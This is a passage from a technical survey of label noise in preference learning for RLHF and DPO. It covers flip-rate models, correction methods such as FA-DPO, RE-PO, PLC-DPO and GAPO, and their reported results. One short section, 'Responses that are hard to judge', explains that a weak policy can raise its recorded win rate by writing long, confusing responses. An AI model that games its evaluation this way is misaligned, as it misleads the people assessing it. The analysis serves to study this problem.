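The relative size of the margins matters when reinforcement learning uses the reward model, because RLHF maximises the average reward over all prompts, minus the KL penalty. Suppose each prompt has two responses and annotators prefer the better one 90% of the time. The true reward difference is 2.20 on both prompts, but the reward model learns 1.82 for verses and 0.32 for doses.

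If a policy update raises the probability of the better dose answer by 10 percentage points and lowers that of the better verse by 5, the total true reward changes by 0.10 × 2.20 − 0.05 × 2.20 = +0.11, but the total learned reward changes by 0.10 × 0.32 − 0.05 × 1.82 = −0.06. Training on the learned rewards therefore discourages an update that would have helped. Even a policy that can treat each prompt separately will stay closer to the reference policy on doses, because the learned reward for moving away is smaller and the penalty is the same.

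A symmetric loss doesn't remove this problem, because its margins depend on how long training lasts. For the same preference and current margin, the expected update on a verse is 4.5 times as large as on a dose question (0.9 against 0.2). If training stops early, the reward differences are again smaller on the noisier prompt.

GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation within each prompt, which cancels any shrinkage by a factor common to all of the prompt's rewards. The reward model's scores already average over the flips, so they lack the extra variance that limits this cancellation when GRPO uses raw verdicts. But standardising also removes real differences between prompts in how much the choice of response matters, so a trivial difference between two verses can count as much as a dangerous dosing error.

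Training directly on win rates has a similar imbalance. Let J_x be the policy's clean win rate on prompt x and KL_x its divergence from the reference policy there. The noisy objective on that prompt is

ε(x) + (1 − 2ε(x))[J_x − (β/(1 − 2ε(x)))·KL_x].

The effective penalty, which was the same for every prompt under uniform noise, is now β/(1 − 2ε(x)). With β = 0.10, it is 0.11 for verses and 0.50 for doses. In the earlier example of two responses that win 60% and 40% of the time, the optimal policy trained on clean labels gives the better response a probability of 88%. With noisy labels, that probability falls to 86% for verses and 60% for doses.

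### Correcting with the average rate

A developer who knows only the mean flip rate of 0.225 might apply the unbiased correction at that rate. For a symmetric loss, this means subtracting 0.225K from the noisy risk and dividing by 0.55. The corrected risks of the two models are 0.17 and 0.35, but their risks on clean labels are 0.30 and 0.25. The correction subtracts the same constant from both noisy risks and divides both by the same positive number, so it can't change which model has the lower risk.

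With the logistic loss, a correction based on the average flip rate is too strong for some prompts and too weak for others. A 90% preference about doses gets a target margin of 0.60, still far below the correct 2.20. The same preference about verses gets an infinite target margin, because the corrected probability is (0.86 − 0.225)/0.55 = 1.15, which is above 1.

Tuning β has the same limitation. Lowering it from 0.10 to 0.055 would cancel uniform noise at the mean rate. In the win-rate example, however, this raises the probability of the better verse to 96%, well past the clean optimum of 88%, and that of the better dose answer to only 67%. Matching the clean optimum on both prompts would require a β of 0.09 for verses and 0.02 for doses.

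### Weighting each prompt

For a symmetric loss, the remedy is to multiply each comparison's loss by 1/(1 − 2ε(x)). This cancels the factor 1 − 2ε(x) on every prompt, leaving

weighted noisy risk = R + K·E[ε(x)/(1 − 2ε(x))].

This is Proposition 2 of Menon and colleagues, and it holds for every model, however limited. In the example, the weights are 1.11 for verses and 5 for doses. The weighted noisy risks are 1.33 for model 1 and 1.28 for model 2, so model 2 again has the lower risk, by the same 0.05 as on clean labels.

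The correction increases variance, because a wrong label on a dose question moves the total 4.5 times as far as one on a verse. If two models are hard to tell apart and differ by similar amounts on every prompt, distinguishing them takes more labels than it would with clean data, by a factor of about the average of 1/(1 − 2ε(x))². In the example that factor is 13, compared with 3.3 for uniform flips at the same mean rate.

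Collecting labels in the right proportions is more efficient than weighting them. With 4.5 times as many comparisons on doses as on verses, the two prompts have equal influence without weights (4.5 × 0.2 = 0.9), and the number of labels needed falls from 13 to about 9 times the number needed without noise. Better annotators would help more, since lowering the flip rate on doses from 0.40 to 0.20 makes each label on that prompt as informative as about nine at the old rate.

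The weights are also sensitive to errors in the estimated rates. If the estimate for doses is 0.45 rather than 0.40, the weight doubles from 5 to 10. With 400 trusted comparisons, the standard error of a rate of 0.40 is about 0.025, so weights within one standard error range from roughly 4 to 6.6. Developers cannot collect 400 trusted comparisons for each prompt, so in practice they have to estimate rates for broad categories, such as medical questions, which leaves variation within a category uncorrected.

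With the logistic loss, using one weight per prompt leaves the target margin of a freely fitted pair unchanged, because it multiplies the loss of both possible labels by the same number. Unbiased or forward correction with the prompt's own flip rate restores the clean margin. Another option is to give the two labels different weights. Qu and colleagues show that the ratio of these weights must equal the clean odds divided by the recorded odds. For a 90% preference about doses, the ratio is 9/1.38 = 6.5, so a label for the better response must count 6.5 times as much as a label for the worse one.

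This ratio depends on the clean preference, which training is meant to discover. Qu and colleagues prove that a second level of optimisation could find the ratio by testing the weighted model on clean preferences. Their practical method uses no clean data. It translates each prompt into Chinese and back, and adjusts the weights so that the model's preference between the two responses stays the same. The proof doesn't extend to this substitute, because a model can prefer the wrong response under both wordings. They also flip labels at random at a set rate in their experiments, so the reported gains over other DPO methods are not evidence about noise that varies between prompts.

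### Which prompts produce disagreement

Evidence from recent datasets suggests that label quality does vary with the prompt, but most of it concerns disagreement and not flip rates.

The clearest breakdown of annotator agreement by task shows surprisingly little variation. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) collected three to five judgements on each of more than 40,000 comparisons, using a scale from −3 to 3 without a zero. It measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, and penalises large disagreements more than small ones.

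| Type of task | Comparisons | Weighted kappa | Standard deviation of preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 18,638 | 0.896 | 2.04 |
| Science and mathematics | 4,918 | 0.894 | 2.06 |
| Code | 8,857 | 0.897 | 1.92 |
| Multilingual | 8,063 | 0.857 | 1.70 |

The multilingual kappa is lower, but those annotators may not have disagreed more. Kappa measures disagreement relative to what would be expected by chance, which is smaller when the scores are bunched together. A rough calculation from the table gives an average squared gap between two annotators of 0.87 for general tasks and 0.83 for multilingual ones. The multilingual annotators also came from a different company and chose "slightly better" more often, so the type of prompt is not the only difference.

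Agreement may be similar across the other tasks because of how the researchers built the dataset. They required annotators to have a relevant degree for the science tasks and work experience for the code, which should reduce errors where they would otherwise be common. The kappa values also cover only the judgements that remained after the researchers kept the three that agreed best on each comparison and dropped any comparison where those three were more than two points apart.

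Filtering of this kind can make the imbalance between prompts worse. Suppose annotators would agree on every pair if no labels flipped, and a developer collects three labels per pair. Keeping only the pairs whose three labels match retains 86% of the verse pairs and 28% of the dose pairs. The remaining labels are more accurate, but verse pairs have 5.6 times the influence of dose pairs, compared with 3.3 times if the developer had kept every pair and used the majority label. Selecting clear verdicts is common. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, for instance, tests its models only on comparisons that participants had marked "much better".

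Long responses are one plausible reason some prompts have higher flip rates. In *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), annotators compared answers to coding questions from the point of view of an invented user. Several said in interviews that they had skimmed especially long responses and relied on rules of thumb. The problem was worst with personalised prompts, which add the user's own requirements and tend to draw longer answers. These are recollections from a small study, but they describe reading errors rather than differences in taste.

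Ghafouri and colleagues argue from decades of survey research that people often have no settled view on abstract or value-laden questions, but usually have a stable preference when the options clearly differ in quality. When they removed the least consistent annotators from a dataset of harm ratings, the majority verdict changed on 18.6% of prompts and the mean rating moved by about 13 points out of 100. The data are harm ratings rather than comparisons between responses, and the change alone doesn't establish which majority was right.

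A reward model's accuracy on a topic does not reliably indicate how often that topic's labels are flipped. Afsharrad and colleagues trained reward models on deliberately corrupted labels and tested them on RewardBench, a benchmark with several categories of prompt. Accuracy on safety questions was 0.897 without added noise and stayed between 0.743 and 0.895 in every noisy condition except fully random labels. They suggest that safety preferences have a clearer signal, which would make them easier to learn than other preferences under the same noise. If so, a model can stay accurate on a category with strong clean preferences even when that category's labels flip as often as any others.

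## Flip rates that depend on the responses

An annotator who compares two long essays is likely to make more mistakes than one who compares two short replies to the same prompt. Under pair-dependent noise, each pair of responses a and b to a prompt x has its own flip rate, ε(x, a, b). If that rate is the same whichever response is truly better, the noisy risk with a symmetric loss is again a weighted average,

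R̃ = E[(1 − 2ε(x, a, b))·R_pair] + Kε̄,

where R_pair is the clean risk on one pair and ε̄ is the mean flip rate. The formula has the same form as for prompt-dependent noise, but now the weights differ between pairs that share a response. A large model can fit two prompts almost separately. It can't do the same for A against B, B against C and A against C, because the three margins must add up.

### The order of the rewards

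If every flip rate is below one half, the majority label for each pair stays the same. The true order then remains optimal under the sigmoid loss. Scaling up a reward function with that order brings the loss on all pairs arbitrarily close to the lowest possible value, so unequal weights on the pairs don't matter. This requires a reward class that can represent the true order with large margins.

The logistic loss is less robust to noise that varies between pairs. Under uniform noise, it always recovers the correct order if all pairs are equally common and each response can have any reward. Under pair-dependent noise, it can get the order wrong even when both conditions hold. Suppose A, B and C have true rewards of 2, 1.5 and 0. A and C are both very long and B is short, and annotators flip 45% of the labels when they compare A with C but flip none on pairs that include B. If the labels follow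 the Bradley-Terry model before flipping, the learned reward ranks B above A.

| Pair | Clean preference | Recorded preference |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| A over C | 0.88 | 0.54 |
| B over C | 0.82 | 0.82 |

If each response is compared once with each of the other two, A's expected number of recorded wins falls from 1.50 to 1.16, while B's stays at 1.20. The rewards fitted with the logistic loss have the same order as these counts, so B ranks above A. The average sigmoid loss approaches 0.34 with the true order and 0.42 with A and B swapped, so the sigmoid loss still ranks A first.

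Flip rates below one half can still reverse the majority preference if they depend on which response is truly better. Suppose annotators record a win for the longer response in 40% of the cases where the shorter one is better, and make no other mistakes. The shorter response then needs more than 83% of the clean preferences to keep its majority. If its share is between 50% and 83%, the recorded majority is wrong, and no symmetric loss can correct it.

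### Close pairs

With the sigmoid loss, ranking a pair wrongly gives a loss at least (1 − 2ε)|p − ½| above the lowest possible for that pair. Close pairs have little influence even when labels are clean, because p is near ½. If annotators also make more mistakes on close pairs, 1 − 2ε is small too. The bound is 0.36 for a 90% preference with 5% flips and 0.01 for a 55% preference with 40% flips. The ratio between these bounds is 36 to 1, compared with 8 to 1 on clean labels.

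A simple model shows how fast the influence disappears. Suppose the flip rate is ½e^(−Δ), where Δ is the true reward difference. Annotators then guess on exact ties and rarely err when the difference is large.

| Δ | Clean preference | Flip rate | Recorded preference | Logistic target margin | Margin as a share of Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.953 | 0.025 | 0.930 | 2.59 | 86% |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.184 | 0.646 | 0.60 | 60% |
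| 0.5 | 0.622 | 0.303 | 0.548 | 0.19 | 39% |
| 0.1 | 0.525 | 0.452 | 0.502 | 0.01 | 10% |

Unlike uniform flips, which shrink the largest margins most, these flips shrink the smallest margins most. When the reward difference Δ is small, the recorded lead over 50% is about Δ²/4 instead of Δ/4, so halving Δ multiplies the number of labels needed to detect the preference by 16 instead of 4. At Δ = 0.1, putting the majority two standard errors above one half takes about 1,600 clean labels or about 177,000 noisy ones.

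Mislabeling one close pair does little harm. The harm matters more late in training, when a good policy generates both responses and most pairs are close. Label flips on close pairs add to the natural variation in close preferences, which the Bradley–Terry model already includes. Im and Li's theorem on labels near the boundary between two clusters concerns only the natural variation.

### Responses that are hard to judge

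Pair-dependent noise is more harmful when a developer trains on win rates, because the policy's responses then influence the flip rate. Suppose one policy writes clear responses that truly win 45% of the time, and the judge makes no mistakes on them. Another writes long, confusing responses that truly win 30% of the time, and the judge flips 40% of those verdicts. The first policy's recorded win rate is 45% and the second's is 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 46%, so training favours the worse policy.

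Any policy that loses more than half of its comparisons can raise its recorded win rate by becoming harder to judge. A policy that wins more than half has the opposite incentive. For example, if a policy truly wins 70% of its comparisons but the judge flips 40% of the verdicts, its recorded win rate is only 54%, so clearer writing would raise its score.

Label noise can also change the equilibrium of a preference game when flip rates differ between pairs. In the earlier cycle, A's win rate against B is 30 points above 50%, B's against C is 20 points above and C's against A is 10 points above. The equilibrium probabilities of A, B and C are 0.33, 0.17 and 0.50. If 40% of the labels comparing A with B flip and no others do, A's win rate against B falls to 6 points above 50%. The equilibrium probabilities become 0.56, 0.28 and 0.17, so C goes from the most common response to the least common.

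### Why the labels can't reveal the rates

If a developer knew every ε(x, a, b), forward or unbiased correction would work with a separate rate for each pair. The difficulty is finding the rates. A recorded preference of 60% fits a clean preference of 60% with no flips. It also fits a clean preference of 90% with a flip rate of 0.375, because 0.375 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.6. In general, when p̃ is above ½, any clean preference p of at least p̃ fits the data if

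ε = (p − p̃)/(2p − 1).

If flip rates can exceed one half, even the direction of the clean preference is unknown. For example, an observed preference of 60% could come from a clean preference of 10% with a flip rate of 0.625.

Under uniform noise, the Bradley–Terry model can supply the missing information because its log-odds must add up across pairs. With a free rate for each pair, that check fails. Suppose a dataset has true rewards r and no flips, so the preference on each pair is p = σ(Δ). Now imagine a second dataset whose true rewards are 2r and whose flip rate is p(1 − p). Its recorded preference is

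p(1 − p) + (1 − 2p(1 − p))σ(2Δ) = σ(Δ),

exactly the same as in the first dataset, on every pair. The flip rates in the second dataset look realistic, falling from 25% on near ties to 20% at Δ = 1 and 5% at Δ = 3. Nothing in the labels can show which description is right. Both give the same order of responses, but doubling the rewards has the same effect on the optimal RLHF policy as halving β, so the two descriptions call for different policies.

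### Information that can settle the rates

A developer therefore has to add an assumption or collect another kind of data. One option is to assume that all pairs in a group, such as those with two long responses, have the same flip rate. If people would be unanimous on some of those pairs without label noise, the flip rate is one minus the largest long-run majority in the group, as it is under uniform noise. For example, if the largest majority is 75% for long pairs and 95% for short ones, the flip rates are 25% and 5%. Developers can create pairs that people would be unanimous on by adding an obviously bad response, but annotators probably make fewer mistakes on these pairs than on ordinary ones, so the estimate may be too low.

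Features that predict errors can help estimate flip rates if they don't also predict the strength of the preference. Suppose short and long pairs have the same mix of clean preferences, but the preferred response gets an average of 80% of the recorded labels for short pairs and 65% for long ones. The lead over 50% is half as large for long pairs, so 1 − 2ε must be too, where ε is the flip rate. This fixes only the ratio, so the flip rates for short and long pairs could be 0 and 25%, or 10% and 30%. If people truly care less about the differences between long answers, this method counts weak preferences as errors.

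Knowing who gave each label also helps estimate flip rates. Suppose three annotators label the same pairs, every pair has one correct label, and their mistakes are independent. Two annotators with flip rates ε₁ and ε₂ then agree with probability ½ + ½(1 − 2ε₁)(1 − 2ε₂). If the three agreement rates are 74%, 66% and 62%, the only solution with every annotator better than chance is 10%, 20% and 30%. But if only 90% of clean labels favor the same response in each pair, and each annotator's clean label is a separate draw, the same calculation gives 18% for the annotator whose true flip rate is 10%, because it counts genuine disagreement as error. The calculation also assumes that each annotator is equally reliable on every pair.

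A trusted subset requires the fewest assumptions about the errors. It has to cover every type of pair, and the clean label must not affect which comparisons are included. For example, if reviewers keep only the comparisons where the clean label matches the recorded one, the subset will appear free of errors.

### The flip model in FA-DPO

Xu, Ye and colleagues take the approach based on features. Their method, flipping-aware DPO (FA-DPO), trains a small flip model alongside the policy. The flip model is a logistic regression,

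ε = σ(ω·h + ω₀),

where h contains two numbers for each of three properties of the pair:

- Length: the average length of the two responses and the absolute difference between their lengths.
- Perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model: the average log-probability that the policy assigns to the responses, and the absolute difference.
- Reward margin: the average implicit reward and the absolute margin.

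Xu, Ye and colleagues argue that long responses take more effort to read and that high-perplexity text is harder to understand. Swapping the two responses changes none of the six numbers, so the flip model can represent annotators making more mistakes when the lengths differ, but not annotators wrongly favouring the longer response.

The margin feature is risky because it allows the doubled rewards described above. A logistic function of the margin can approximate the flip rate p(1 − p) well enough to match the noise-free label frequencies to within two percentage points at every reward difference. On a dataset with no flips, FA-DPO could therefore learn margins twice the true size, infer flips that never happened, and fit the data almost as well as it would with the true margins and no flips.

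The loss is the forward correction with each pair's own rate,

−log[(1 − ε)σ(u) + εσ(−u)],

where u is the policy's margin towards the recorded winner. The same loss trains both models. Its derivative with respect to ε is

(2σ(u) − 1)/[ε + (1 − 2ε)σ(u)].

A label that contradicts the policy raises the estimated flip rate, and one that agrees lowers it. At ε = 0.2 and a margin of 2.2, the derivative of the log-likelihood with respect to ε is 3.1 for a contradicting label and −1.1 for an agreeing one. These average to zero when 26% of the labels contradict the policy, which is the share that a 90% preference and a 20% flip rate would produce.

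### The alternating updates

Training begins with ordinary DPO on the noisy labels, which Xu, Ye and colleagues call a warm-up. The algorithm then repeats three steps:

1. Draw a batch of comparisons.
2. Hold the policy fixed and update the flip model for a set number of steps.
3. Hold the flip model fixed and update the policy for a set number of steps.

The warm-up relies on neural networks' tendency to learn general patterns before they memorise wrong labels. On HH_Golden, a version of Anthropic's dataset with a wide quality gap between chosen and rejected responses, the warm-up raised accuracy from 85.0% to 98.6% with 20% of labels flipped and 20 batches for each model per round.

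Too much warm-up could be harmful, however. If the policy trains until it predicts the recorded preference p̃ on every pair, the flip model fits best with a rate of zero, because the policy already accounts for the labels. With ε = 0, the loss is ordinary DPO, so the policy doesn't change. FA-DPO can improve on DPO only if the policy has not yet fit the errors, or if the flip model can fit them more easily than the policy can.

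### What the convergence theorem assumes

Xu, Ye and colleagues prove one result about each model. Theorem 4.3, which the section on known flip rates discussed, covers the policy when every flip rate is known and none equals one half. Theorem 4.5 covers the flip model. It states that gradient descent on ω with a small enough step size η satisfies

‖ω_next − ω*‖² ≤ (1 − ημ)‖ω − ω*‖²,

where ω* contains the true parameters and μ is a positive constant. The error therefore shrinks by at least a fixed factor at each step.

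The theorem requires the policy's predictions to equal the clean preferences exactly. If they did, the policy would need no further training. The features must also vary independently, so that no feature is a combination of the others. The proof also assumes that every clean preference differs from ½ by some minimum amount, since a pair with an evenly split preference carries no information about flips.

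The paper describes this part of the training as a convex logistic regression, which is correct only if every clean preference is unanimous. For a 90% preference, the loss on a single label lies between −log 0.9 and −log 0.1 for every ω, and a bounded function can't be convex unless it is constant. The proof establishes the necessary curvature only near ω*, so training must start close to ω*.

Neither theorem covers the alternating procedure, in which both models start out wrong. No theorem could cover it without restricting how the flip rate depends on the pair, because different rewards and flip rates can produce identical labels.

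### Flips decided by a threshold

For the experiments on UltraFeedback, the researchers kept only comparisons with a score gap above 0.5, which left 42,400 of the 61,100 training comparisons. They then built a random logistic model on the features described above and flipped a label whenever its output reached 0.8. They adjusted the model's parameters until the desired share of labels was flipped.

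The threshold makes each flip certain or impossible, even though the output looks like a flip probability. At an overall flip rate of 40%, 40% of the pairs have a flip rate of ε = 1 and the rest have ε = 0. This violates the condition that every rate is below one half, and a corrected loss that uses one rate for all pairs can't fix it.

In these tests, Xu, Ye and colleagues gave FA-DPO's flip model only the length features, to imitate a mismatch with real errors. But the noise also depended on length, so at least part of the rule was built into FA-DPO in advance.

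The table gives the accuracy (%) of Pythia-1B, a small language model, on clean UltraFeedback test pairs.

| Labels flipped | DPO | Label smoothing | Robust DPO | ROPO | FA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 68.2 | 67.2 | 70.1 | 70.8 | 73.1 |
| 10% | 61.8 | 62.6 | 65.9 | 64.9 | 67.2 |
| 20% | 58.6 | 59.0 | 61.7 | 58.9 | 69.8 |
| 30% | 55.4 | 56.7 | 56.9 | 55.2 | 71.0 |
| 40% | 51.9 | 53.9 | 47.7 | 54.1 | 70.8 |

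The decline in the DPO column is about what one would expect if the policy learned the flip rule along with the preferences. A model that would be right on 68.2% of clean pairs but reverses 40% of its answers has an accuracy of 0.6 × 68.2 + 0.4 × 31.8 = 53.6%. On HH_Golden the same calculation gives 59.8%, and DPO scored 58.6%. Robust DPO's accuracy at the 40% flip rate is below chance.

FA-DPO is more accurate at 40% flips than at 10%. This makes sense when errors follow a rule, because a label known to be wrong is as informative as one known to be right. Once the flip model has learned the threshold, it can in effect restore the clean dataset. Real annotators are unlikely to err every time on one side of a threshold and never on the other, so the 19-point gain over DPO is weak evidence that FA-DPO would help with ordinary annotation errors.

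The gap is also smaller when measured by text quality. At 40% flips, the policy's win rate against the starting model was 69.8% for FA-DPO and 64.4% for DPO, even though DPO's accuracy was close to chance. When no noise was added, the flip model had all the features and only the dataset's own errors to find. FA-DPO then led ROPO by 2.3 points in accuracy, but its win rate of 66.9% was no better than DPO's 67.0%. The accuracy figures are averages over five random samples of the test set, so they don't measure how much the results would vary between training runs.

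### Estimating whether each label is wrong

*RE-PO* (2026) attaches the error rate to the annotator and infers the probability that each label is correct. It uses expectation-maximisation, a standard algorithm for data with a hidden variable, which alternates between estimating the hidden variable and updating the model. Here the hidden variable is whether the label is right. With the logistic loss and an annotator whose flip rate is ε, Bayes' rule gives the probability that a label is correct as

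w = (1 − ε)σ(u)/[(1 − ε)σ(u) + εσ(−u)].

At ε = 0.2, the weight w is 0.97 for a label that agrees with a margin of 2.2 and 0.31 for one that contradicts it. The policy then trains on the recorded label with weight w and on the reversed label with weight 1 − w. The annotator's new reliability is the average of w over that person's labels.

Under this model, the comparison's weight in the gradient is w − σ(u), which equals its weight under forward correction. FA-DPO identifies the noise from features of the responses, while RE-PO can identify it by comparing annotators with one another, provided that each has labelled enough comparisons.

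RE-PO provably recovers each annotator's true reliability if the model is perfectly calibrated and each update uses the whole population of data. Calibration means that the predicted probability matches the clean preference, so this theorem too assumes an accurate policy. If the policy predicts 99% on pairs where people truly agree 90% of the time, the estimated flip rate converges to about 9% even when no label is wrong. If the policy has already fitted the recorded frequencies, the estimate gradually falls to zero, as in FA-DPO.

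*RE-PO* applies its method to DPO, IPO and two other objectives, and reports gains of up to 7.0% in win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of general instructions. The method did less well as a baseline in *PLC-DPO*, where its win rate against ordinary DPO averaged 49.2% across 57 combinations of dataset, model and benchmark.

### Clean, flipped and tied labels

PLC-DPO adds a third possibility, that the pair is too close for its label to mean much. It starts from the policy's margin u towards the recorded winner, subtracts a running average of recent margins and divides by their standard deviation. The result, s, determines three scores:

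- clean: c₁ + s/τ
- flipped: c₂ − s/τ
- tied: c₃ − |s|/τ′

The constants c set the starting weights, and τ and τ′ control how sharply the scores respond to s. A softmax turns the scores into three positive weights that add up to 1. The clean weight multiplies the usual DPO loss, the flipped weight multiplies the same loss with the label reversed, and the tied weight multiplies log(1 + e^|u|), which is smallest at a margin of zero. Training starts with the usual DPO loss and gradually mixes in this combined loss, mostly on pairs where one weight is much larger than the others.

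The only evidence about the noise is how the policy's own margin compares with the average, which can be misleading. Suppose the average margin is 2, the standard deviation is 1, and a pair has a margin of 1. The policy gives the label a probability of 73%. But the standardized margin s is −1, so with equal starting weights and τ = τ′ = 1, the flipped weight is 0.79 and the clean weight is 0.11. The loss then pushes the margin down, although nothing suggests that the label is wrong.

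The measured weights are consistent with this concern. When the researchers corrupted 5% of the labels, the average flipped weight was 0.265, and at 30% corruption it was 0.470. The average rises with the corruption rate but is far above it in both cases. The paper states that the weights are not calibrated probabilities and leaves a theoretical analysis to future work.

At 20% corruption, the flipped weight separated flipped labels from unflipped ones with an AUROC of 0.731, meaning that a random flipped label had a 73.1% chance of getting a higher flipped weight than a random unflipped one. Guessing would give 50%. The weights are therefore informative, but they also assign reversed updates to many correct labels.

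The tied weight rises only slightly with human disagreement. On MultiPref, a dataset with several annotators per pair, it averaged 0.081 for unanimous pairs, 0.090 for pairs with divided opinions and 0.100 for pairs that most annotators called a tie. The weight seems to help when ties are common. After the researchers replaced 30% of the training pairs with pairs of equal score, PLC-DPO won 68.5% of comparisons against DPO trained on the same data, while RE-PO won 51.6%. In ordinary training, removing the tied state lowered the average win rate only from 59.0% to 57.6%, while removing the flipped state lowered it to 51.6%.

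### Weights learned from clean preferences

Of these methods, the meta-reweighting method of Qu and colleagues allows the most general label errors. Its noise model gives each pair two flip rates, one for each value of the clean label, so it can describe annotators who wrongly favour the longer response. If people truly prefer the shorter response 70% of the time, but 40% of the labels for it flip and none of the labels for the longer response do, the recorded labels favour the shorter response 42% of the time. To restore the clean target, a recorded label for the shorter response must count (0.7/0.3)/(0.42/0.58) = 3.2 times as much as one for the longer response.

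Qu and colleagues prove that, whatever the flip rates, a second level of optimisation can find such weights by testing the policy on clean preferences. These clean preferences make it possible to identify the noise, but their selection must not depend on the clean label.

In the idealised setting of the theorem, however, the noisy labels do not affect the result. If the two weights on each pair can take any positive values, they can produce any margin from any recorded preference. The best margin then depends only on the clean preferences, so training directly on those would give the same result. Noisy data become useful only when the weights follow a shared rule, so that a small trusted set can correct many other pairs.

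The practical version implements such a rule with a small network that takes the sum and difference of the two implicit rewards and outputs a weight for the comparison. But it also replaces the clean preferences with the back-translation check, and a policy that has learned to favour long answers would usually pass that check.

### Ratings that disagree with their neighbours

Pan and colleagues look for label errors by comparing similar examples. Their reward model, SelectiveRM, learns from ratings of single responses, so the error rate depends on one prompt and one response rather than on a pair of responses.

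The method uses optimal transport, which finds the cheapest way to match one collection of items to another. One collection contains the recorded ratings and the other contains the model's predictions. Matching recorded example i to prediction j costs

‖z_i − z_j‖² + ℓ(r_i, r̂_j),

where z_i and z_j are fixed embeddings of the two texts, r_i is the recorded rating and r̂_j is the model's prediction. A match is cheap only if the texts are similar and the rating agrees with the prediction. The method matches only a fraction κ of the data, leaves out the most expensive part, and trains on the matches it keeps.

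This method works if correct ratings agree with those of similar responses and wrong ones do not, as when errors are random. But if annotators overrate every long, confident answer, the wrong ratings agree with one another, and the method may discard the few correct ones. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that errors which imitate a systematic pattern could make it fail.

The paper's Theorem 3.4 bounds the clean risk by the transport cost plus a term for the errors that remain. The bound covers only the examples that the method keeps, so it may not hold for the types of response that the method leaves out. It also assumes that the loss satisfies the triangle inequality. The paper lists squared error and cross-entropy as possible losses, but neither satisfies this assumption.

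In tests with artificially flipped labels, SelectiveRM had a mean squared error of 0.063 on HelpSteer, compared with 0.083 for ordinary training, and 0.057 on PKU-SafeRLHF, compared with 0.089. The best value of κ was close to one minus the overall error rate, so a developer still needs a rough idea of how many labels are wrong.

### A test with length-dependent flips

*Learning Where It Matters* (Cho, Kim and Kim, 2026) introduces geometric anchor preference optimization (GAPO), which measures how fragile each pair's margin is instead of estimating errors. For each batch, GAPO shifts the model's parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the average margin fastest, and records how far each pair's margin falls. Pairs whose margins fall further get less weight. The paper offers no guarantee of robustness to noise.

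Cho and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B on HH-RLHF after flipping labels according to length, so that shorter responses appeared better. They compared GAPO with DPO and with Dr.DPO, a variant designed for unreliable labels. The table gives accuracy (%) on test pairs.

| Labels flipped by length | DPO | Dr.DPO | GAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3 | 66.2 | 66.8 |
| 10% | 51.7 | 62.1 | 63.3 |
| 20% | 54.3 | 49.2 | 58.3 |
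| 30% | 54.3 | 48.3 | 56.6 |
| 40% | 52.0 | 44.9 | 52.0 |

Which labels were flipped affected accuracy more than how many. DPO's accuracy fell to 57.0% with 40% random flips, and fell further with only 10% length-dependent flips. Some of the difference may be variation between runs, because DPO scored lower with 10% length-dependent flips than with 20% or 30%, but all of its length-dependent results are below 57.0%.

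Dr.DPO fell below 50%, so it ranked more than half of the test pairs backwards. This is probably because a length rule is easy to learn, so the model soon fits the flipped labels, and Dr.DPO treats labels that fit well as reliable. GAPO was more accurate at flip rates of 20% and 30%. The paper describes it as the strongest method at flip rates of 20% and above, but at 40% it tied with DPO, two points above chance.

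## Language models trained on deliberately flipped labels

To test most of these methods, researchers swap the chosen and rejected responses in a random share of a dataset's comparisons, train a policy on the result, and measure how often a judge, usually another language model, picks the policy's responses over a fixed opponent's. The table lists four sets of tests.

| Tests by | Models | Data | Added flips | Judge |
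|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chowdhury and colleagues | GPT-2 large | 10,000 pairs of film reviews | 40% | Sentiment classifier |
| Liang and colleagues | Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B | UltraFeedback, Alpaca Comparison, TL;DR | 20%, 40% | GPT-4 |
| Nishimori and colleagues | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 20,000 pairs each from HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback | 20%, 30%, 40% | GPT-4o-mini |
| Wang and colleagues | Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen-3-1.7B | HH-RLHF, TL;DR | 20%, 40% | GPT-5 |

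None of the main results tables shows how much results vary across training runs. Nishimori and colleagues used ten random seeds, but only to sample responses from each trained policy. Their significance tests therefore don't show whether the methods would rank in the same order after a second training run.

### Film reviews with 40% flips

Chowdhury and colleagues trained GPT-2 large to continue IMDb film reviews with positive sentiment, given the first 20 tokens of each. A classifier scored the sentiment of each continuation, and they kept only pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.1. The clean label always favoured the continuation with the higher score, so every clean preference was unanimous (p = 1). They flipped 40% of the labels and trained for 1,000 updates of 16 comparisons each. The same classifier then scored the finished policies, so this evaluation agrees with the clean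 labels by construction.

The table shows the final scores alongside each loss's target margin for a unanimous preference with 40% of labels flipped, assuming label smoothing at the same rate.

| Loss | Target margin | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| Label smoothing | 0.08 | 0.83 |
| IPO | 0.10 | 0.82 |
| DPO | 0.41 | 0.88 |
| SLiC | 1 | 0.90 |
| Robust DPO | infinite | 0.99 |
| DPO without flips | infinite | 0.99 |

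The scores follow the targets almost exactly. Robust DPO reached 0.99 by 200 updates, while DPO's score moved between 0.72 and 0.93 during training. The spread of DPO's final scores is about what would result if 12% of its reviews were plainly negative and the rest plainly positive.

This test favours robust DPO. Its infinite target is correct when preferences are unanimous, and the score includes no penalty for moving away from the reference policy, so methods that push margins further tend to score higher. Lowering β would also let DPO move the policy further from the reference, because a given margin then allows a larger change in the probabilities.

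The researchers also ran a version with a reward model and PPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm often used in RLHF. The policy scored 0.78 with the ordinary loss, 0.87 with label smoothing and 0.94 with the unbiased correction. Smoothing thus helped the reward model, although it hurt DPO.

### Dialogue and summaries with 40% flips

The next table gives win rates (%) for the other three sets of tests. The last column shows the best method other than the first three.

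| Tests by | Model and data | DPO | Smoothing | Robust DPO | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | Mistral, UltraFeedback | 82.7 | 58.9 | 83.2 | ROPO, 87.7 |
| | Mistral, Alpaca | 65.8 | 62.1 | 66.3 | ROPO, 74.0 |
| | Mistral, TL;DR | 49.6 | 49.4 | 52.6 | ROPO, 75.8 |
| | Llama-2, UltraFeedback | 54.0 | 54.2 | 55.9 | ROPO, 66.7 |
| | Llama-2, Alpaca | 44.7 | 48.2 | 49.9 | ROPO, 54.5 |
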